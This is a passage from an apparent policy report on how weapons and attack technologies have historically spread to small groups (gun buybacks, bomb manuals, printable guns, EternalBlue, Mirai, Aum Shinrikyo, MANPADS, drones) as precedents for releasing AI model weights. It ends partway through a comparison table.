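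From 1995 South African police, who were worried about rifles reaching criminals at home, joined Mozambican police in searching for caches left over from Mozambique's civil war. The searches did not depend on owners coming forward. The police destroyed tens of thousands of guns, blowing up most of what they found on the spot. By contrast, the United Nations peacekeepers who had collected nearly 200,000 weapons in Mozambique a few years earlier destroyed only a small share of them, and some of the rest went back into circulation.

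These programmes can buy many more rifles for the same money soon after a war than at its height. According to the Small Arms Survey's *Price Watch*, a FAL, a common military rifle, cost thousands of dollars in Libya at the height of the 2011 war but only $500 to $800 by February 2012. A government also needs to stop new rifles arriving, or sellers can use the cash to replace the ones they handed in. Killicoat found that guns cost more under effective governments, which suggests that ordinary policing can help to keep them scarce.

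### Tracing, treaties and deactivated guns

Since 2005, United Nations members have had a non-binding agreement to mark every new gun, keep records and help each other trace guns that criminals or armed groups have used. Tracing is mainly useful for finding where guns leak from. In Mexico, for example, about 90 percent of the guns that the authorities submitted for tracing by 2006 led back to the United States, although they had submitted only about a quarter of the guns they seized. Investigators in Iraq and Syria used serial numbers to show that Islamic State fighters had weapons that eastern European factories had sold to the American and Saudi governments. Tracing could not get the guns back in cases like these.

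The Arms Trade Treaty, which 154 countries voted for in 2013, was meant to stop such transfers in advance. It bans exports that a government knows will be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. In less clear cases, the exporting country weighs the risks itself. Piccini (2020), in *The Legality of Small Arms Production*, objects that this lets governments judge their own sales and that the treaty has no effective means of enforcement. Russia, China and India abstained from the vote, and the United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

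Piccini would rather limit production, because nearly 1,250 companies in more than 90 countries make small arms and will find buyers whatever the trade rules are. They make about eight million guns a year, less than 1 percent of the number already in the world, so even a complete halt would take decades to reduce the total by much. But new guns may do disproportionate harm, since smugglers take them where demand is highest, as they seem to have done in Mexico.

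The European Union had a narrower problem with guns that dealers had supposedly made harmless. In January 2015 a gunman murdered four hostages at a kosher supermarket in Paris. A Slovak shop had legally sold his rifles as blank-firing guns, and someone had converted them back to fire live ammunition. Each EU country had its own standards for deactivating weapons, and some deactivated guns were easy to restore. After gunmen killed 130 people in and around Paris that November, the EU quickly adopted a common standard, which applied from April 2016. Owners could keep guns deactivated under the old rules as they were unless they sold them or took them to another member state.

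The new standard closed a gap, but it would not have prevented the November attacks. The gunmen used Kalashnikov-type rifles, at least some of which the Yugoslav state factory had made decades earlier. When Slovakia tightened its law, traffickers moved to another kind of converted gun. Nobody has produced a good estimate of how many attacks the rules prevented.

### Does a control have to come early?

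Controls on automatic weapons seem to work when they come early and fail once there are too many guns, partly because guns last for decades. American registration and the freeze applied to a small number of machine guns, and each one stayed on the register. Countries that acted late had a harder task, because every rifle they missed could remain usable for decades.

Australia is the clearest exception. It acted when the country already had about three million guns, and still removed a large share of them. It had police who could enforce the ban and no land borders, and few gun owners thought they needed a semi-automatic rifle to stay alive. El Salvador had none of these advantages. The number of guns seems to matter less than whether the state can make owners hand in their guns and stop them from buying replacements.

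Mexico is also a partial exception. Its criminals already had guns in 2004, but killings rose after they gained a new supply of rifles. Restricting new guns can therefore be worthwhile in a country that has many old ones, even if the benefit takes years to appear.

Controls on ammunition might work better in such countries, because people use it up and have to buy more. The Small Arms Survey mentions reports that fighters use a weapon less when its cartridges are scarce, but it did not have enough data to confirm them.

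Early controls did not protect the United States from conversion devices either. Congress had controlled machine guns for more than 80 years by the time the devices became common, but it had left ordinary pistols on sale, and a buyer needed only a pistol and a device to make a machine gun.

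## What happened when weapon designs and attack software were published?

Anyone who has a copy of a bomb manual, a gun design file or a program for breaking into computers can make more copies at almost no cost, and nobody can recall them all. Police therefore can't seize them, trace them or buy them back as they can with rifles. This makes published instructions and software the closest precedents for published model weights.

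Bomb manuals, gun design files and attack software leave very different amounts of work to the user. Someone with a bomb manual still has to find the materials and build the bomb without getting caught or setting it off by accident. A design file lets a 3D printer make some parts of a gun, but the user has to get the other parts and assemble the gun. Attack software can do nearly all the work once someone starts it.

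### Bomb manuals

Johann Most, a German anarchist living in New York, took a job in an explosives factory to learn the trade and in 1885 published *The Science of Revolutionary Warfare*. The next year someone threw a bomb at police during a labour rally at Haymarket Square in Chicago, and eight policemen and at least three civilians died. Prosecutors used Most's book as evidence against the anarchists they put on trial. According to *The Wrong Hands* (Segal, 2015), a review of Ann Larabee's history of weapons manuals, they successfully argued that the book's presence near the defendants was enough to convict them. Illinois hanged four of the defendants. Nobody ever identified the bomber, so it is not known whether he had read Most's book.

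Larabee, an English professor, wrote the book Segal reviewed, which covers manuals from Most's to those on the internet. Randall Law, in Law and colleagues, considers it the most important predecessor of Cronin's book. Larabee found that the information in the manuals was nearly always easy to get elsewhere. Pacific Standard's *Shelf Help* summarises her argument: newspapers, textbooks and government guides such as the Department of Agriculture's *Blasters' Handbook* contained the same material, and the official versions were usually more accurate. If so, each new manual added very little risk.

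The most famous manual is *The Anarchist Cookbook*, which William Powell wrote at 19 and published in 1971. He compiled it from sources such as military manuals and police books on bomb disposal. Larabee argues in *The legacy of William Powell and The Anarchist Cookbook* (Oxford University Press, 2017) that nothing in the manual was new and that very few crimes have been traced to it. Of the millions who read such manuals, Larabee writes, only a handful try the instructions, and "almost never effectively". Several mass murderers owned the book, including the Oklahoma City bomber Timothy McVeigh, but Larabee rejects the claim that it was a source for their crimes.

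Anderson (2016), in *The History of Do-It-Yourself Weapons and Explosives Manuals in America*, gives the *Cookbook* a bigger role. He says it played an important part in teaching American radicals of the 1960s and 70s, including the Weather Underground. But it was published in 1971, so it can't have taught anyone in the 1960s, and three members of the Weather Underground had already died in March 1970 when a bomb they were making exploded.

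In *Books as Contraband*, Breinholt (2018) uses court records to make a better case. A man in Nevada testified that he and an accomplice had followed the book to build three devices before they mailed another to a state trooper's home. A man in Chicago said he had relied on it to modify a gun. Breinholt believes the book contributed to the deaths of innocent people, but the only killing he ties to its instructions is a strangling in Michigan. The killer had underlined a passage on how to strangle someone, which a person can do without a book.

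After Congress asked for a study, the US Department of Justice (1997) tried to measure how often bombers used published instructions. Federal investigators recovered instructions that suspects had taken from the internet in connection with at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings between 1985 and June 1996. This was a tiny share of the total, since the FBI was recording about 3,000 bombings and attempts a year by the mid-1990s. But few people had internet access for most of those years, and the count left out printed books. Bombings increased almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, and the department had no data on how much of the increase was due to published instructions.

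The department's cases also show how hard it would be to remove the information. A suspect in Topeka, Kansas, admitted copying a bomb from an article in *Reader's Digest* about the hunt for a murderer. In Massachusetts, two boys aged 11 and 14 badly burned themselves using a recipe they found online.

Published instructions have occasionally helped someone carry out a serious attack. In 2010 al-Qaeda's English-language magazine printed directions for a homemade bomb in its first issue, and two brothers used them to attack the Boston Marathon in April 2013. Their bombs killed three people and injured more than 260. The brothers had little experience and no organisation behind them, so the article probably gave them real help. Such cases are rare relative to the number of people who have been able to read articles like this.

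### The 1999 law on teaching bomb-making

Someone posted instructions for a similar bomb online within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on teaching bomb-making for criminal purposes. The Senate approved the ban several times, but House and Senate negotiators kept removing it from the final bills, and it became law only in August 1999.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), the law covers people who teach, demonstrate or distribute information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction, but only if they intend the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or know that a particular recipient intends to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

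Congress kept the 1999 law narrow because the First Amendment protects free speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that the government can punish people for advocating crime only if they mean to cause imminent lawbreaking and are likely to succeed. Courts have given the government more room to punish someone who helps a particular person commit a particular crime. The 1999 law therefore does not cover ordinary publication, such as selling a manual to strangers when the publisher neither wants nor knows of a crime.

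Prosecutors have rarely used the law. In 2003 a young anarchist who ran a website with bomb-making instructions got a year in prison. In 2020 a soldier got 30 months for explaining bomb-making to an undercover FBI agent. The law lets the police arrest people like the soldier before anyone builds a bomb, but it hardly reduces the supply of instructions. Joe Biden, who co-sponsored a bill against online bomb recipes, read one aloud in the Senate, and Pacific Standard points out that it reached the internet through the Congressional Record.

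A lawsuit did get one manual withdrawn. A hired killer who murdered three people in Maryland in 1993 had followed much of the advice in *Hit Man*, a Paladin Press book. The victims' relatives sued, and in 1999 Paladin paid them and stopped selling the book, but people had already put the text online. The case was unusual because Paladin had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it meant criminals to use the book. In *Explosive contents*, a Lansing City Pulse article, Larabee said that legislating against manuals could threaten free speech, since popular novels contain bomb-making instructions too.

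### Printable guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a company founded by a Texas law student named Cody Wilson, published files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that fires a single shot. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then ordered the company to take them down, saying that posting them online amounted to exporting a weapon. By then, copies were already on file-sharing sites.

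The Liberator was a poor weapon, and buying or stealing an ordinary pistol made more sense for most criminals. Later designs were much better. *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism* describes online communities in which designers, testers and enthusiasts constantly work on new models. Most of them are hobbyists with no interest in violence. In March 2020, a designer in Germany released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun meant for people in countries with strict gun laws. It became the most popular printed gun in the world, according to The Conversation's *Gun control is dead and we killed it*.

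Printers also became cheaper and more common. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) quotes an industry estimate that the number worldwide rose from 30,000 in 2012 to over 3 million, and some now cost a few hundred dollars.

Nobody has a good count of crimes committed with printed guns. ABC News reports that American police recovered about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes and reported them to federal authorities in 2017, and nearly 27,500 in 2023. These figures include guns people assembled from kits of factory-made parts, which were probably the majority for most of the period. Printed conversion devices, such as Glock switches, may do more harm than printed guns.

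Records of extremists are more precise. HSToday identifies the October 2019 attack in Halle, Germany, as the first terrorist attack with partly printed guns. The gunman failed to get into a synagogue and killed two people nearby. His homemade weapons kept jamming, and police said the printer had made only non-essential parts. *Printing Terror*, a 2024 study of right-wing extremists, covers 35 incidents worldwide. In December 2024 a gunman killed the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in New York with what police say was probably a printed gun.

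Thirty-five incidents in about a decade is not many, particularly as such counts include arrests made before anyone fired a shot. An earlier review of nine cases by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, found that printing a gun still took considerable time and effort. Many of the people involved had also tried to make explosives. A 2024 study by ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, examined 118 cases in which European right-wing extremists obtained guns between 2019 and 2024. Besides printing guns, they bought them legally or on the black market, and stole them from soldiers and police. So an extremist who couldn't print a gun would often have had another way to get one.

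Ordinary criminals have shown some interest in printed guns. In 2023 three men became the first people in Britain convicted of trying to supply them to other criminals, and were sentenced to a total of 37 years in prison. The largest known users are rebels in Myanmar, who took up the FGC-9 after the 2021 military coup because they had few other weapons. Even for these rebels, printing was mostly a stopgap, and many moved to factory-made rifles when they could capture or buy them.

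### Courts and printer laws

Defense Distributed sued the State Department in 2015, and in 2018 the government agreed to let it publish its printable gun files. A federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement after several states objected. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes how New Jersey then made it a crime to give such files to anyone without a manufacturer's licence. The company spent several months mailing the files to customers on USB drives. Since 2020 it has published them online again, but it screens visitors and excludes unlicensed people in New Jersey.

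The company and a gun rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, challenged the New Jersey law as censorship and lost in February 2026. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote that the First Amendment covers some computer code, but not purely functional code that nobody uses or intends to use to express anything. The plaintiffs hadn't explained enough about their files for the court to tell which kind they were, and they had declined a lower court's offer to let them add the details. The court therefore upheld the dismissal without deciding whether a gun file could ever count as speech.

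The appeals court refused to rehear the case in April, Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. In August Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide when the First Amendment covers code. The Court has since told New Jersey to respond, according to Edwards (2026) in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*. Thirteen years after the Liberator started the dispute, the basic legal question is still open, and designers replaced that gun long ago.

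Some states now want to control the printers as well. A New York law signed in May 2026 bans the distribution of gun files. The Reload's *New York Bans Digital Gun Files* (2026) explains that the law also bans unlicensed people from possessing the files with intent to make a gun. From 2029 at the earliest, new printers will need technology that detects gun parts and blocks their printing. This requirement will start later if a panel of experts decides that it isn't feasible.

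California passed a similar law in September. Morales (2026) reported in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* that it exempts existing printers and depends on a technical standard that nobody has written yet. The head of an industry association told ABC News that he supported both states' efforts but that "it's not going to work", because people would alter the designs or print them elsewhere.

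Some evidence already suggests that controls on parts work. *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026) cites state figures showing that the number of untraceable homemade guns recovered in crimes in California fell by 37 percent between 2021 and 2025. This is probably in large part because California and the federal government both restricted gun kits in 2022. The printing files remained easy to find throughout. Gun crime in California was also falling, so the restrictions may not explain the whole decline.

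### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue is a program that exploits a flaw in how Windows computers share files. The US National Security Agency developed it and used it secretly for years. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had stolen some of the agency's tools. Microsoft fixed the flaw the following March, apparently after a warning from the agency, and the group published EternalBlue a month later.

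| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya begins to spread | 105 |

WannaCry was a *worm*, a program that spreads between computers by itself. It locked people's files and demanded a ransom. Within days it infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It would have infected many more if a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, had not found a way to switch it off on the first day. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, which had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. A later study of hospital records found no increase in deaths. Estimates of the worldwide damage run into billions of dollars, though the attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransom.

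NotPetya did more damage. The attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread from there to multinational companies. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid couldn't recover their files. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, and lost up to $300 million. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion.

The American and British governments blamed both attacks on states rather than small groups: North Korea for WannaCry and Russian military intelligence for NotPetya. American prosecutors later charged individuals from both countries. Both states had capable hackers and might have found another way to attack without EternalBlue, but criminals used it too. The security company Proofpoint found that one gang had been using it to hijack computers and mine cryptocurrency since early May at the latest, and possibly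 since ten days after the leak. The mining did less visible damage, and many victims probably never noticed it.

The patch could have stopped WannaCry almost completely, but many organisations had not installed it. The security company Kaspersky found that about 98 percent of the infected computers it could see were running Windows 7, for which a free patch had been available since March. Old software is a common explanation for the infections, but at most about 2 percent of those computers could have been running Windows XP, for which Microsoft did not offer a free patch until after the attack began.

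Organisations delay patches because they have to test them first and because restarting machines interrupts work. Hospitals also had scanners and other equipment that they could not update themselves. England's health service had received warnings in March and April to install the patch, but the health department had no formal way to check whether hospitals had done so.

Patching was less effective against NotPetya, which could also steal passwords from an infected computer and use them to get into others on the same network, including patched ones. A company that had patched nearly all its computers could still lose most of them because it had missed one. Since NotPetya could spread in both ways, nobody can say how much of the $10 billion in damage was due to EternalBlue.

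### Mirai

Small groups caused most of the harm from Mirai, a program that took over internet-connected devices such as cameras and home routers. It did this mostly by trying factory passwords that the owners had never changed. It combined the devices into a *botnet*, a network of hijacked devices that one person controls, and used it to flood websites with traffic until the sites stopped working.

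Three American men aged about 20 created the Mirai malware in 2016, partly to attack the servers of rival *Minecraft* hosting businesses. In September they used it against the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers computer crime, in one of the largest attacks recorded until then. On 30 September one of them published the source code, apparently so that having a copy would no longer be evidence of having written it.

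Other people started using the Mirai code almost at once. On 21 October attackers used a Mirai botnet against Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unavailable to many users for much of the day. The attackers seem to have been aiming at Sony's PlayStation network. One of them, who was a minor at the time, later pleaded guilty to taking part. In November a British hacker used his own Mirai botnet to attack a Liberian phone company on behalf of a rival. He also knocked about 900,000 internet customers in Germany offline while trying to take over their routers.

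Manos Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 separately run groups of Mirai control servers. Infections peaked at about 600,000 devices in late November, up from 200,000 to 300,000 in September. Some of this growth came from new users' improvements to the code. Publication therefore increased both the number of attackers and what they could do, although the original botnet had caused serious damage before the code was published.

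Mirai's victims were in a worse position than WannaCry's. The websites under attack could not fix the hijacked cameras, and the cameras' owners usually noticed nothing and had little reason to fix them. Many devices also had no simple way to install an update. Governments eventually made manufacturers responsible for securing new devices. California banned shared factory passwords from 2020 and Britain brought in similar rules in 2024, but neither rule removed the devices that people already owned.

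The police did catch the creators, who had lost control of their code by the time they pleaded guilty in 2017. They avoided prison by helping the FBI with other cases.

### How long did the harm take to arrive?

Harm followed the software releases within weeks, while manuals and gun files took years to play a part in a major terrorist attack.

| Release | Early major attack | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
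| Al-Qaeda's bomb article, mid-2010 | Boston Marathon, April 2013 | Nearly 3 years |
| Liberator files, May 2013 | Halle, October 2019 | Over 6 years |
| EternalBlue, April 2017 | WannaCry, May 2017 | 4 weeks |
| Mirai source code, September 2016 | Dyn, October 2016 | 3 weeks |

The comparisons in this table are rough. The Halle gunman did not use the Liberator, so the figure for guns is the time until a gun of any printed design appeared in a terrorist attack. The table also leaves out the many manuals and programs that nobody is known to have used in a major attack, and it compares attacks that killed people with attacks that mostly cost money.

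The main reason for the difference is probably how much work was left to the user, but it isn't the only one. States and criminals were already attacking computers every day when EternalBlue and Mirai came out, so skilled people were ready to use the new tools. These attackers could reach millions of targets without leaving home and had a good chance of avoiding arrest. Few people want to bomb a crowd, and those who do must usually risk their lives or their freedom.

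A model that only gives advice about building a weapon is more like a manual, while one that can break into computers by itself is more like attack software. On this evidence, the model that can break into computers should lead to harm much sooner after its release. Little harm in the first few years would not be very reassuring about either kind of model, since printed guns took seven years to develop from the Liberator into the FGC-9.

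Mirai's code has also remained in use long after its release. In May 2025 a botnet built from it attacked Krebs's website again, with about ten times as much traffic as in 2016.

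## Why have small groups made little use of some deadlier technologies?

Historians write about dynamite and the Kalashnikov because so many small groups used them, and this creates a selection problem. Suppose that nine out of ten weapons that spread were cheap. That alone would not tell us whether a low price helps a weapon spread, because nine out of ten weapons that failed to spread might also have been cheap. A feature predicts spread only if this ratio is well above 1:

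(share of technologies that spread that have the feature) ÷ (share of technologies that did not spread that have it)

Studying only the lethal technologies that spread to small groups doesn't show what share of such technologies spread. The rival explosives that Cronin discusses help a little, but they were close relatives of dynamite. Biological weapons, chemical weapons and portable anti-aircraft missiles are a harder test, because each can kill more people in one attack than a rifle can, and small groups have wanted all three.

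These cases are also a biased sample. Governments and researchers record them because they are frightening, and a group that considered such a weapon and gave up usually leaves no record.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in the 1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, plus offices in three other countries, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the apocalypse was coming. After the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election in 1990 and won hardly any votes, Asahara decided to bring about the apocalypse himself.

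That year, members drove trucks around the Tokyo area, spraying what they believed was botulinum toxin near the parliament, the imperial palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and the police did not notice. One member reportedly fell into a tank of the supposed toxin and was unharmed. In 1993 they released what they hoped was anthrax from the roof of a cult building. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like Aum waste their time. The cult had probably never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium.

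The cult killed more people with sarin, a nerve agent. Its 1994 attack in Matsumoto killed eight people, and in March 1995 it attacked five Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. The subway attack killed 13 people and injured 6,252, according to a newspaper column quoted by Wittes (2011) in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*. A fourteenth victim died in 2020. There is no reliable figure for how many people the cult meant to kill, but it had been building a plant to make sarin by the tonne, so it clearly hoped to kill far more. In 2004, the Madrid bombers killed about 190 people on commuter trains with stolen dynamite and far less money than Aum had.

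*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders, some of them on death row, to explain how its weapons programmes worked. Much of the explanation is about how the cult was organised. The leaders did most of the important work themselves to keep it secret, so they could not use other people's skills. The strict hierarchy let Asahara start and fund a programme quickly, but it also gave power and money to people badly placed to judge whether the work was going well.

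The cult also had the wrong skills for biological weapons. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had studied virology, but both of the cult's main biological weapons depended on bacteria. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." With chemical weapons, he added, a person with the right training can "follow the recipe". The cult's leading chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry.

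It is hard to tell how much of the failure was due to the difficulty of biological weapons and how much to Aum itself. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, blames the cult's bungling about as much as the difficulty of the weapons. The cult's other projects support this. It bought Kalashnikovs and equipment to make more, but seems to have completed hardly any of its own, although factories in more than 20 countries had produced them. Bleek also argues that several other obstacles would have stopped the biological attacks even if the cult had obtained dangerous germs. A better-run group would therefore have got further, but might still have failed.

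In 1990 the Japanese police disrupted the Aum Shinrikyo cult's weapons programmes, largely by luck. That autumn they arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid, dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and did not return to biological weapons in earnest until 1992. When the police later had evidence that the cult was making chemical weapons, they could not prosecute, because no Japanese law banned making poison gas. Danzig and his co-authors conclude that even occasional police pressure can seriously disrupt such a programme.

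They also warn against taking comfort from Aum's failures. The cult persisted through several accidents and several failed attacks before it succeeded with sarin.

### The record of biological attacks

Aum's failures are typical of biological terrorism. Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, found 33 biological attacks in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2019, or 0.02 percent of the attacks it records. They killed nine people and injured 806. Most of the injuries came from one attack in 1984, when a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill, none of whom died.

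Other counts differ because they define an attack differently. CTC Sentinel's *Going Viral* found 38 in the same database over the same years. Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear*, weapons, used a database that includes plots and threats as well as attacks:

| Type of weapon, 1990–2020 | Events | Deaths | Deaths per event |
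|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 434 | 965 | 2.2 |
| Biological | 123 | 19 | 0.15 |
| Radiological | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Only 20 of the chemical events involved sarin, and the largest category was unidentified poison, so the chemical total doesn't mean that nerve agents have become common.

The deadliest biological attack on record, a series of anthrax letters posted to American journalists and politicians in 2001, killed five people. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 and reports that only the anthrax letters killed anyone. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had worked on anthrax for the US Army for decades. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove the case. If the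 FBI was right, the attack was the work of someone inside a government programme.

We can learn little about rare disasters from a record this short. Even if each biological attack had a 9 percent chance of killing a very large number of people, about one in 20 runs of 33 attacks would include no such disaster. The true chance is probably much lower, since many of the attackers had no means of causing mass deaths. But a few large attacks cause most deaths from terrorism, so the low average death toll of past biological attacks is only weak evidence about how deadly the worst one could be.

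### The argument from tacit knowledge

In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains why biological weapons are so hard to make. She studied the American, Soviet and South African state programmes as well as Aum's, and argues that information and expertise are not enough. Success also depends on how a programme organises and manages its people, and secrecy makes this harder because it keeps them from learning from one another.

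The best evidence comes from the Soviet Union. Scientists at a Russian institute developed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and detailed instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's article *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the factory needed five years to produce the weapon. Its staff succeeded only after some of the original scientists came to work beside them. They then spent three more years adapting the process to local equipment, skills and conditions, and the final product differed from the original. The factory had state money and protection throughout, and no small group would have either.

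Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Individuals have work habits they may not be aware of, which newcomers can learn only by working alongside them. A team has knowledge that no single member holds, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An organisation's routines can also help or hinder its scientists. Developing a weapon takes several stages, each needing different skills, so a tool that makes the first stage easier may leave the whole project as difficult as before.

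Stepnogorsk is a limited guide to terrorism because the Soviet Union wanted a standard weapon in large quantities, while a terrorist might settle for something small and unreliable. The anthrax letters weaken the claim that no individual can hold all the necessary knowledge, at least for a small attack. But they fit the rest of the argument well, because the suspect had spent a career acquiring the skills. People can also take such experience with them, as the Russian scientists did when they went to Kazakhstan.

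Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that tacit knowledge is not much of a barrier now that AI models can advise people.

Tacit knowledge matters less for chemical weapons, as Danzig's remark about recipes suggests, yet chemical weapons are also rare. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), think this is mainly because they are hard to make and use. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical weapons research in the 1990s and early 2000s but never developed a serious capability. In their view, terrorists do experiment, but rarely at the frontiers of knowledge, and are better at finding new uses for ordinary products. In the 1970s, for example, the IRA adopted a Swiss timer meant to remind drivers about parking meters.

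### Portable anti-aircraft missiles

A small group can use portable anti-aircraft missiles, or MANPADS, without having to make anything. One person can carry and fire a missile that can bring down an airliner, and the newer models take little training to use. Armies have had them since 1967, and factories have made more than a million, according to AINonline's *State Department* (2011).

Even so, attacks on civilian aircraft are rare. *Acquisition and Use of MANPADS Against Commercial Aviation*, a 2019 RAND Corporation study by Zeigler, Hou and colleagues, lists 65 between 1973 and 2007 and none from then until the end of 2018. The attacks killed more than 1,000 people. The study says that upwards of 60 aircraft were hit, but its list allows for 60 at most, because three attacks involved no launch and two missiles missed. The State Department had earlier counted just over 40 aircraft hit.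 Large jets often survived. Of the 17 targeted, 7 crashed, compared with 34 of the 41 propeller planes.

Of the 65 attacks, 59 took place in countries at war, including 22 in Angola, where the rebel group UNITA had American support, and seven in Afghanistan. Most of the groups got their missiles from foreign governments. States were also the main source of Kalashnikovs, but they gave away far fewer missiles than rifles. About 20 countries can make the missiles, civilians have no use for them, and a village gunsmith cannot copy the guidance system.

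Governments have also tried to recover or destroy missiles. After the Soviet army left Afghanistan, the CIA tried to buy back the American Stinger missiles it had given to the rebels. The journalist Steve Coll reports in *Ghost Wars* that the agency paid between $80,000 and $150,000 for each one, and that about 600 of the original 2,300 were still missing in 1996. The United States was still buying missiles on the black market in 2005, according to a Homeland Security official's conference remarks in Aviation Today's *The Complexities of Civil Counter-MANPADS* (2005). A buyback makes more sense for missiles than for rifles, because there are fewer to find and a seller can't easily replace one.

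Destroying stocks has been a bigger effort. Between 2003 and 2011 the United States and other governments destroyed more than 32,500 portable anti-aircraft missiles in over 30 countries. A U.S. Department of State account of its weapons removal work gives a total of more than 43,000 since 2006, but this includes anti-tank missiles. Zeigler and co-authors cite an estimate that 750,000 portable anti-aircraft missiles still exist, so these programmes have removed only a small share. But they concentrated on badly guarded stocks, which were the most likely to leak.

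It is hard to credit these controls with the whole decline, because armed groups' access to the missiles grew in the same years that attacks on civilian aircraft stopped. Looters emptied Libya's armouries in 2011, and rebels captured missiles in Syria. The RAND study names 57 armed groups that had or probably had the missiles. IFALPA's *MANPADS* (2026), a position paper by the international pilots' federation, estimates that such groups hold several thousand. Small groups have used these missiles a good deal in war but little against airliners. Many probably preferred to save them for the military aircraft that were bombing them, and the RAND list leaves out attacks on military aircraft.

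### Small drones

A small drone can also be used to attack from the air, but anyone can buy one in a shop. The Chinese company DJI began selling its first ready-to-fly model in 2013. In October 2016 an Islamic State drone carrying a hidden bomb killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq, and within months the group was regularly using drones to drop small explosives on Iraqi troops in Mosul. The American general Raymond Thomas later said that the Iraqi advance nearly stopped on a day when 70 drones were in the air.

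Broekaert and Clarke cite research that found the programme new in four ways. The group used drones to drop explosives, guide artillery and vehicle bombs, and film propaganda, all without a state sponsor. Hezbollah, which had flown military drones years earlier, got them from Iran.

Violent groups typically take up a technology in three stages. Early attempts go badly, then better commercial products and better tactics lead to a sharp rise in effective use, and finally governments respond. The second stage explains much of the drone's advantage over the missile. DJI improved its drones every year for photographers and hobbyists, and the Islamic State got the improvements at the retail price. DJI had also automated much of the flying, so operators needed less skill. The group's vehicle bombs depended more on its own engineers, and the bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul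 in 2017, after many of those engineers had died.

Mexican cartels took up armed drones a few years later. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, give these figures for their attacks:

| Year | Recorded drone attacks |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 |
| 2021 | 107 |
| 2022 | 233 |
| First half of 2023 | 260 |

At the rate of early 2023, that year's total would have been more than double 2022's. No comparable figure seems to exist for any later period, and Kempkey and colleagues were still citing the mid-2023 number in August 2026. The attacks have continued. In October 2025, drones dropped explosives on a prosecutor's office in Tijuana. But these figures don't show whether there were 500 attacks a year by 2026 or several thousand. Some of the early rise may also reflect better recording, since the authorities had little reason to count drone attacks separately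 when there were only a handful.

The figures also count attacks, not deaths. News reports more often describe wounded people, damaged houses and villagers fleeing than large numbers of dead. Drones let a cartel attack more often and at less risk to its own members, but each drone carries only a small explosive.

Skill matters even for a product this easy to use. In 2025 Ukrainian investigators were looking into reports that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones. The steep rise in drone attacks in Mexico came before those reports, so training in Ukraine cannot explain it, but such training could make later attacks more effective.

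### Comparing the cases

The table brings together the historical cases. Many of the entries are rough, and the last column covers different periods and kinds of harm.

| Technology | Price | Legitimate demand | Skill needed | Material chokepoint | Ease of copying | Lag to first serious use | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | Cents per pound | Very high | Low | Few before the 1880s | Needs a factory | 12 years | Low hundreds of deaths by 1920, outside Russia |
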